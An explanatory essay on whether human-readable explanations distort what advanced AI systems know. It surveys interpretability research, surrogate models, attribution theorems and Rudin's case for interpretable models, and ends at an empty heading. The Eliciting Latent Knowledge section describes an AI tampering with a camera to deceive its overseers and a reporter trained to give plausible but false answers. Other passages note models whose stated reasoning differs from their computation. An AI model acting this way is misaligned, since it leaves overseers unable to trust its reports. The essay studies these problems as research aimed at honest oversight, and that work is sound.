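# Does requiring human-understandable explanations from advanced AI systems distort what they know?

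## What it means to ask an AI for an explanation humans can follow

Interpretability, or explainability, is the effort to put the workings of an AI system into terms that people can follow. A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation in order to contest the decision or do better next time, a patient may want to understand a diagnosis, and whether a hiring decision was lawful may depend on whether race entered into it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what engineers train systems for, which is accuracy on test cases, and what people want from them, which includes more than that.

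Today's most capable AI systems are hard to explain in terms humans can understand, because nobody wrote the rules they run on. Some researchers think that requiring such explanations also does damage, because an account simple enough for a person to follow will compress or falsify what the system computes. Whether they are right depends largely on what "explanation" and "know" mean, and people on different sides of the debate often use these words differently.

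### From input to answer

A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers and computes an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sums and passes the results on. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output over a great many examples and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so they differ from input to input.

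A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how. The model turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a list of numbers. Its layers rework these lists and move information from earlier words to later ones, and the model then gives a probability for every possible next word. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. A program picks a likely word, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Models learn these probabilities by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of existing text. In a second phase of training, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and the training process further adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the higher-rated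 ones more likely.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word goes back into the model as input, so later steps can build on it, and models often answer better as a result. This makes the chain of thought an unusual kind of explanation, because it may help produce the answer it explains. But nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it records everything that contributed to the answer.

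### What a model "knows"

According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the usual technical definition is that a model knows a fact if it answers the corresponding question correctly. That definition is unsuitable for asking whether explanations distort what a model knows, because it rules out any knowledge that the model's words fail to convey.

A more useful convention is to say that a model knows something if researchers can show that the information drives its behaviour, or can recover it from the activations.

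Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of information that drives behaviour. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude, Anthropic's model, answers "Austin". Researchers found a pattern of activations for Texas partway through the computation. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The information about Texas therefore helped produce the original answer, whatever one thinks about the model's mind.

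Researchers usually recover information from a model's activations by training a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property from the activations alone. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for facts that models hold without expressing. They paired each question's correct answers with plausible wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. One kind of score used only the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, and the other used a probe. On about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or married whom, the probe found more knowledge in all three of the small open models tested, with an average relative gain of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though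 the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, that a probe may pick up leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, or something that merely tends to accompany the property in question. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones, scoring over 80% on a set of common facts. When the set included negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Recovering information from activations is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than an intervention like the Texas swap.

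None of this settles whether models have beliefs. In ordinary usage, knowledge is belief that is true and well supported, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats it as a further question whether any internal state of a language model is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards such a state would have to meet (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model) and are open to the possibility that no state meets them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different questions and decisions about the same uncertain fact, and tested whether a single number, read as a degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked responses correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting these models,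 and set aside whether it is literally correct. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) instead uses the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which it applies to structures inside the network that help explain its behaviour. The working convention is compatible with any of these positions. It also allows for knowledge with no human name, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may reuse a stable unit of information for which people have no word.

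### Legible, faithful, plausible

An explanation is legible if a human, or a weaker model standing in for one, can follow and check it, even if the explanation is entirely wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, while a plausible one convinces people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the system's actual reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case of all. They add that human approval measures an explanation's plausibility and cannot establish its faithfulness, because anyone who already understood what the model did would not need the explanation.

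The distinction between an understandable explanation and an accurate one is much older than AI. Lipton mentions hiring and college admissions, where committees have attributed their choices to virtues such as "leadership", while journalists and social scientists have often found racial or gender discrimination behind those choices. An explanation such as "she showed more leadership" is easy to follow and hard to object to, but it may not be the real reason the committee chose her.

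A language model's explanation can also differ from its computation for innocent reasons. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. Yet when a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way.

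An explanation can be more or less faithful to the reasoning behind a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates that reasoning and so "by definition loses information." They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would rather ask when an explanation is faithful enough to use. Measuring faithfulness is still an unsolved problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

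Fidelity is a narrower notion and much easier to measure. It applies when the explanation is itself a model that makes predictions, such as a short list of rules fitted to imitate a network (a surrogate):

fidelity = matching outputs ÷ inputs tested

If the rules and the network agree on 930 of 1,000 loan applications, fidelity is 93%. When outputs are numbers that rarely match exactly, researchers instead measure the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

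Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match a network's. Two models can produce the same outputs through different internal processes, and high fidelity doesn't show that the outputs are correct. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network, with a fidelity of 0.92. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the real costs, and the surrogate for only 67%. A plain linear model fitted directly to the data accounted for 78%. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed apparently explains the network's advantage over a plain linear model.

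### Four harms

"Distortion" covers several different complaints, and an example helps separate them. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because of the output of a neural network that weighs forty facts about the applicant, and the bank has to send a letter explaining why.

The letter might omit information, naming the applicant's debts and late payments, both of which counted, but not the other thirty-eight facts. It might simplify, stating that more debt means a lower score, which is true for most applicants but not all, because the effect of debt in the network fades at high incomes. Or it might be false, attributing the decision to late payments when the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor. The boundaries between omission, simplification and falsehood are not sharp. A letter that lists two minor factors and leaves out the decisive one contains only true statements, but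 it would lead most readers to believe something false.

Requiring an understandable explanation can also make a system's decisions worse, even when the explanation is accurate. Suppose a regulator insists that every refusal rest on factors the bank can name in its letter, and the bank rebuilds its network to use five facts instead of forty. The letter may now be complete and true, but the new network will refuse different people, perhaps with more mistakes.

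### Where the requirement applies

Which of these harms can occur depends on the point at which someone imposes the requirement.

The requirement can be met with a post-hoc explanation, an account added after the system has produced its output. Lipton contrasts this with transparency, meaning some understanding of the mechanism itself, and notes that human explanations may well be post-hoc too, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. Post-hoc explanations can omit, simplify and mislead. Their main attraction is that they don't change the model, so an opaque system keeps all its predictive power. The risk of falsehood is greatest when developers tune explanations to satisfy readers. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game while a second learned to produce the explanations that human players had given. Nothing in that system ensured that the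 second model's text reflected the first model's reasons.

The requirement can also apply in training. Developers can reward a model for reasoning that raters find readable, using the same methods that reward answers raters like. All four harms are then possible. Because training changes the weights, the model may come to solve problems differently, for better or worse. It may also learn to write a tidier account, which may be less complete or less honest, while the underlying computation stays much the same.

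Finally, the requirement can apply to the design of the network. The standard example is the concept bottleneck, a network that must compute its answer from a layer of features that humans have named. A network that reads X-rays, for instance, might have to score a list of visible signs and base its diagnosis only on those scores. The typical harm is a change in the model itself, because information that fits none of the named concepts can no longer affect the answer. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the list of concepts omits something relevant. Newer versions recover accuracy by also passing along unnamed information, but nobody can read that information, so the explanation is again incomplete. The explanation can also be false. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, and cite attention, a component of language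 models that some researchers took for a built-in explanation until tests cast doubt on it.

### The views and the points in dispute

There are four main views on how much human-readable explanations distort what advanced AI systems know. The first is that they must distort it, because such systems compute with more distinctions than people can name or keep in mind. The second, held by defenders of interpretable models, is that a model simple enough to read often loses little accuracy, so nobody needs to explain an opaque one. The third is that a good explanation can simplify as long as it keeps what its reader needs. The fourth is that systems solve hard problems in the readable reasoning itself, so legibility would be more a source of ability than a limit on it.

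These views part on five points:

1. Do the reasons that a model states match what produced its answer?
2. How much reasoning can a model do outside readable text?
3. Does rewarding a readable explanation change the reasoning, or only the account of it?
4. What does readability cost in accuracy?
5. Can anyone translate knowledge that has no human words, and check the translation?

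## The view that human-readable explanations must distort

People who hold that readable explanations must distort what an AI system knows can draw on four independent arguments. A reader can take in only so much detail. Human graders may reward an answer for being believable rather than true. Some of what a system has learned may have no name in any human language. And people are often wrong about the causes of their own choices, though their explanations are the usual standard for a machine's.

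### Compression

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points to the repeated finding that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of explaining. This limits how much an explanation can contain. Any explanation short of a full list of weights and activations loses something, and because models have no such limit, explanations of larger models must leave out a larger share of what happened.

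A small example shows that the loss can be mild or total. Suppose a bank's system looks at three yes/no facts about each applicant, so there are eight possible kinds of applicant. One version of the system approves anyone with at least two yeses. Another, which no bank would use, approves anyone with an odd number of yeses, a rule called parity.

| Steady job | Savings | Clean record | Majority rule | Parity rule |
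|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | approve | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |

Suppose the explanation may mention only one fact. Then no explanation of the majority rule does better than one like "the bank approves people with steady jobs". It gives the right answer for six of the eight applicants and fails only where savings and record both point the other way, so its fidelity is 75%. Adding a second fact doesn't help. Job and savings settle the four cases in which they agree, but the record decides the other four, and an explanation that omits it can be expected to get only half of those right.

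For parity, a rule based on the job alone gives the right answer for four of the eight applicants, which is no better than flipping a coin. Rules based on two facts do no better. Two applicants who differ in only one fact always get opposite decisions, so a rule that ignores that fact gives them the same answer and is right about only one of them. With forty facts, a rule that used thirty-nine would still match only half the decisions.

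Yet anyone can understand the parity rule "count the yeses and approve if the number is odd", which is short, complete and exact. The example limits how many facts an explanation may mention, but that doesn't measure how hard the explanation is to follow. A general proof that readable explanations must fail needs a better measure of simplicity.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proposes one. He treats an AI system as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. The complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Parity has a very short program, so on this measure it counts as simple. Rao's complexity gap theorem is then:

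if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, which would contradict the theorem's assumption about how complex f is.

The theorem is nearly true by definition and hard to dispute, but it guarantees only one mismatch between the explanation and the system. An explanation that is wrong on just one of a billion possible inputs is consistent with it.

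Rao then presents a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which states that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error. The proof assumes that there is a limit to the complexity people can understand but none to the complexity of models. Any interpretable explanation of a model above the human limit therefore contains some error. Rao asserts that this error stops being negligible when the model is complex enough, but the proof does not establish this. The bound he relies on concerns the worst single mismatch and equals the smallest possible change in any one output, so it does not grow with the model's complexity. With yes-or-no outputs, one wrong answer in a billion is enough to reach the bound, and with continuous outputs the bound can be arbitrarily small.

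The remaining part of the argument is still useful to legislators. A law that requires "full explainability" without setting a tolerable level of error requires an explanation as complex as the model, which nobody could read. Rao wants regulators to choose openly among three options: limit the complexity of the systems that companies deploy, accept a stated level of error, or give up on explanations that people can follow and look for another standard.

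Neither theorem establishes how large the error is on the inputs that matter. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter essay about Rao's results, gives the example of a system that classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation of the system might be wrong only for combinations of measurements that no human eye can produce, and a doctor would lose nothing by relying on it. Defenders of simplification would not call that distortion. But the explanation stays accurate only as long as the system receives the same kinds of inputs. A new group of patients, a new scanner or someone deliberately feeding the system odd images could expose the errors.

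Some of Rao's other results support the optimists. An explanation that only has to hold near one case can be simpler than one that must hold everywhere, and if the output barely changes there, a single number is enough. Real data also rarely fill the space of possible inputs. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 measurements, but the inputs that occur vary in only about ten independent ways. If the model's output changes smoothly, halving the tolerated error multiplies Rao's bound on the complexity needed by roughly 1,000. If all 1,000 measurements varied independently, the multiplier would have more than 300 digits.

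A small average error is not always harmless, though, as Eshbaugh's insurance example showed.

Other impossibility theorems concern feature attribution, a widely used kind of post-hoc explanation that scores each input feature's contribution to one output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties that many people consider desirable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

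Bilodeau and colleagues proved that users of any such method cannot count on doing better than random guessing on some questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to that feature at all. Suppose, for example, that a credit score depends only on income, and one applicant's score is 50 points above the baseline. Completeness requires the method to give income +50, whether the score is still rising with income at that point or has already peaked and is falling. An applicant who reads the +50 as advice to earn more could therefore end up with a lower score.

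The theorem requires a class of models that includes many functions built from straight segments, as ordinary neural networks do, and a baseline that includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also sets a demanding standard, because the user's inference must work for every model in the class. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not confined to contrived models. They also cite a clinical trials study that interpreted scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem undercuts that inference.

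A simple solution is to test the model directly. Someone who wants to know how a higher income affects the model's output can raise the income, run the model again, and repeat this as often as necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, in which the user decides exactly what the question is and then queries the model. Attribution scores are also reliable for linear models, and a model's gradient (the rate at which its output changes with each feature) is reliable for very small changes.

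*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that scoring features one at a time can fail even on extremely simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and that scoring whole groups avoids the problem. Parity is similar, since the effect of any one of its three facts on the decision can't be stated without mentioning the other two. All this is a strong argument against reducing an explanation to one number per feature, but a much weaker one against explanation in general.

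### Incentives

Compression cannot be the only concern, because some questions need only a one-word answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how a capable system might come to answer such a question incorrectly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The vault's sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate, so the owner has an AI do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage of a safe diamond can come from a safe diamond or from a tampered camera, so the search may find actions that protect the diamond or actions that tamper with the camera.

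If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has stolen the real one and rigged the picture, its computation must contain information about the tampering. So the owner adds a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can grade the reporter's answers only in cases where they are sure what happened, so they train it on those and hope it will also answer honestly in the cases they cannot judge.

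Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has represented about the diamond. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
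| A thief takes it and rigs the camera | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases resemble the top two rows, but the owner bought the system for cases like the bottom row. Both reporters get all the training cases right and earn the same score, so nothing in the data favours the translator. If the graders make even occasional mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

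Better graders would reduce the problem but not remove it. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person plan the tampering and label the results, since the planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a reporter could pass that test by simulating a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a human could devise. It would then fail only when the AI exploited something no human understood, such as an obscure fact about transistors that let it corrupt the system's memory. AI assistants could teach the graders more, but an AI may learn useful patterns in training faster than people can understand them, even with help.

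This objection is stronger than the one about compression, because the simulator's answers are short, clear and convincing but false in the case that matters. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human approval measures plausibility, so training on that approval can produce answers that are plausible but false.

When the simulator and the translator score equally, Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find, and they look for ways to favour the translator. A penalty on complexity might do so, because a simulator needs a working model of human reasoning, while a translator needs something more like a dictionary. That fails if the predictor's internal picture of the world is so vast that the dictionary becomes more complex than the model of a human. They consider a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor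 has already done. The simulator might still take less computing time if the training cases are easy for a human to reason about.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original proposal, describe the further idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. This would favor a translator, which tells apart situations that look the same on camera, over a simulator, which gives the same answer in both. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers at random.

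The list of failures sounds worse than it is, because Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can tell one coherent story in which it fails. This is a reasonable way to search for a method that works in the worst case, but it gives no estimate of how often real training would produce a simulator. They also saw many promising approaches that nobody had explored. The argument does show that good marks from human graders cannot by themselves establish that a reporter is honest. Researchers will need experiments to find out whether they can bypass the reporter and read the answer from the activations.

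### Missing concepts

Translating an AI's knowledge into human terms also requires human concepts that correspond to it. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think in terms of solid objects and fluids while an AI represents only atoms. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about a messier case, in which a system's internal units do not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. In 2021 they thought large language models might already do some of their computation this way, and might become less comprehensible as they approached and passed human ability.

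On this view, an explanation in existing words has to leave out some distinctions or approximate them with the nearest available terms. Suppose a network detects a pattern in lung scans that predicts disease but has no name in any textbook. A doctor's closest phrase might be "irregular shadow", which would also describe many scans that lack the pattern.

Giving people the AI's better model of the world may not remove the need for translation. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict footage very accurately with the model and still not know how to use it to find out where the diamond was.

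But a system can describe something without having a word for it. A list of atomic positions does not mention diamonds, yet it determines whether there is one on the pedestal, and a long enough procedure could work that out. The difficulty is that the procedure may get longer with each layer between the system's terms and human ones (objects, molecules, atoms, fields). The argument from missing concepts then becomes largely the same as the argument from compression.

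People can also learn. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens giving humanity the code of the simulation we live in. Discovering that code unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but learning how its parts correspond to everyday things while watching it run might take only a few years. People also mostly want to ask about things they already have words for, such as whether the diamond is there or whether late payments counted against them. For everything else, Christiano and colleagues discuss possibilities but don't measure how much of what a network computes is hard to translate.

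### The human precedent

Psychologists had reason to doubt people's explanations of their own judgements long before computers were expected to explain theirs. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, presented as a consumer survey in a store, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings arranged from left to right and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked why they had chosen that pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people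 with the smell of the garments.

Their account of where such answers come from matters more for AI than the error itself. They proposed that people use their existing theories about behaviour to judge which causes would be plausible, rather than consulting a record of what happened in their heads. In another experiment, students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change how strongly the scene affected them. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same.

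Even when people correctly report what influenced them, they may be right by luck. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, just under a third credited his hint. But Maier had shown some participants a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

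A language model that learned to explain itself from human text could go wrong in this way, and Claude's claim to have carried the 1 looks like an example.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than people were at reporting it. Participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only part of the cause. If shoppers tend to hold off on the first items they see and favour later ones, as Nisbett and Wilson suggest, then "this pair seemed better" could be an honest report of the last step in the decision. The experiments also don't rule out accurate reports under other conditions, such as when people are trained and interrupted in the middle of a decision.

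Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed one of those studies and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They urged psychologists to ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it. Other psychologists defended verbal reports as good data when combined with other evidence, and distinguished what people say while working on a problem from what they say when questioned afterwards.

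Even if the finding held in full, it would be about people. Sarkar notes that people can't sample the activations of their own neurons, whereas an engineer can in principle rerun any of a network's decisions and inspect every step. He doubts that this helps as much as one might expect, because someone still has to summarise the activations, and the summary is another explanation. But an engineer can at least change an activation and see whether the answer changes, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California. Sarkar also observes that people explain themselves to one another well enough for most purposes. For example, an employee who was late can tell her manager that her bus didn't come, without describing what happened in her brain.

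## The view that interpretable models lose little

The arguments for distortion assume an opaque system with a separate explanation attached to it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should usually not build the opaque system, at least for decisions such as bail, loans and medical treatment. If people can read the model itself, it is its own explanation, so nothing gets lost in explaining it. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily comes at the expense of interpretability.

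Her claim is mainly about structured data, which means tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She wrote that once such data is well prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than short lists of rules or simple weighted sums. She learned this while predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly.

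### Explaining a black box with a surrogate

The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and fit a surrogate to it. One popular method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains one prediction at a time:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from an email.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
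3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the results, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the mismatch between g and the original model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

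Suppose a spam filter gives an email containing the words "free" and "prize" a 90% chance of being spam. The chance falls to 30% without "free", 80% without "prize", and 20% without either. A linear surrogate can match all four results exactly by starting at 20% and adding 60 points for "free" and 10 for "prize". Suppose another filter gives 90% when both words are present and 20% otherwise. No linear surrogate can match this filter, because the effect of each word depends on whether the other is present. If all four versions of the email count equally, the best-fitting surrogate predicts 37.5% for an email with only one of the words, nearly twice the filter's 20%.

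Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation when a model behaves like this, but it did well in their tests. They trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words from any one review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. They also deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it after seeing only its predictions. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three did, and the number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25.

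Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and someone who doesn't know which cases those are can't trust the explanation of any one of them. If the surrogate agreed on every case, it could replace the black box.

The second half of this dilemma applies only to surrogates that cover every case. A LIME surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one case, so even a perfect one could not replace the model. The first half is weaker if users can find out where an explanation fails, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can measure and report how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. An incomplete explanation may also be enough to expose a defective model, as Crook, Schlüter and Speith argue in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023). They add that some, but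 not all, methods that draw on a network's internals have passed basic checks of faithfulness.

Rudin's objection that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features is harder to answer. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model fairly well by using race. The resulting explanation could be that the model predicts a defendant's arrest because he is black, even though the model does not use race directly. Whatever the merits of surrogates as idealisations, Rudin would rather call them "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

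### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Something like this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partially reconstructed the score and found that its relationship with age seemed to be nonlinear, whereas ProPublica had assumed a straight line. Once they subtracted an estimated curve for age, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. Outsiders can't settle whether they do, because the formula is secret.

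With Rudin among the co-authors, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a readable model that could do the same job. They took the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial, and tried to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, found this model:

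- If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS minimises the share of people it misclassifies plus a penalty for each rule. In the main experiments the penalty was 0.005, so a rule had to reduce the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point to be included. The algorithm also proves that no other list built from the same conditions would score better.

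Across ten test sets, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test set to another, so the half-point difference is negligible. Random forests (large collections of decision trees) and several other standard methods did not do significantly better. Even a list that used only age and prior offences had similar accuracy.

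The tie between COMPAS and the rules is weaker evidence than it seems. Because 54% of these people faced no new charge, always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time, and neither COMPAS nor the rules did much better. When the available facts predict so little, a complex model has little room to outperform a simple one. COMPAS is also a poor proxy for modern AI, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin believes people could understand it if its owner published it. The result for random forests is better evidence that complexity was unnecessary here.

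Still, the short list has practical advantages. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The rules also make it easier to discuss fairness. Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted new charges more often for black people than for white people. The lists make it easy to see a likely reason, which is that the black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer criminal histories, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people. This doesn't make the rules fair, but it helps critics identify what to dispute.

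### Why a simple, accurate model should often exist

Rudin has a general argument that COMPAS is not a special case. It starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event: many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models that come close to the best one. If L(f) is the average error, or loss, of a model f, and f* is the best model in the class under consideration, then

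Rashomon set = all models f with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the small extra loss that the analyst is willing to accept.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, showed why a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They treat every possible model as a point, with similar models close together, and assume that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ of it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, the simple model closest to the ball's centre lies inside the ball, and therefore inside the set, so it is almost as accurate as the best model. If the set has room for several such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model for each.

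According to Rudin (2025) in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, noise in the data tends to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck, such as an illness next year, which the data doesn't record. A very flexible model fits some of this luck in the training data and then does badly on new applicants. Analysts respond by choosing less flexible models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

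The argument assumes that simple models can approximate complicated ones. If "simple" means using fewer facts, the parity rule (approve if the number of yeses is odd) violates that assumption. Real tables rarely follow such a rule, but nobody can be sure in advance. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest a rough test. If several very different algorithms perform similarly on the data, a simple model may well match them.

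Even when a simple model is known to exist, finding the best short rule list or scorecard is a hard computational problem. CORELS nevertheless solved the Broward County case in under a minute. Rudin partly blames weak search methods for simple models' bad reputation. Breiman judged decision trees by a 1984 algorithm that chose each split without considering the whole tree. Rudin also thinks his idea of a simple model was too narrow. A linear model changes predicted risk by the same amount for each year of age, but the actual risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, including models that can represent this curve.

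Results from credit scoring support Rudin's view. In 2018 the company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, won a prize, and found no difference in performance between readable and opaque models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents a single decision tree for the same data with about 72% accuracy, comparable to deep learning and boosted trees (trees added one at a time to correct earlier errors).

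### How readable models compare on tabular data

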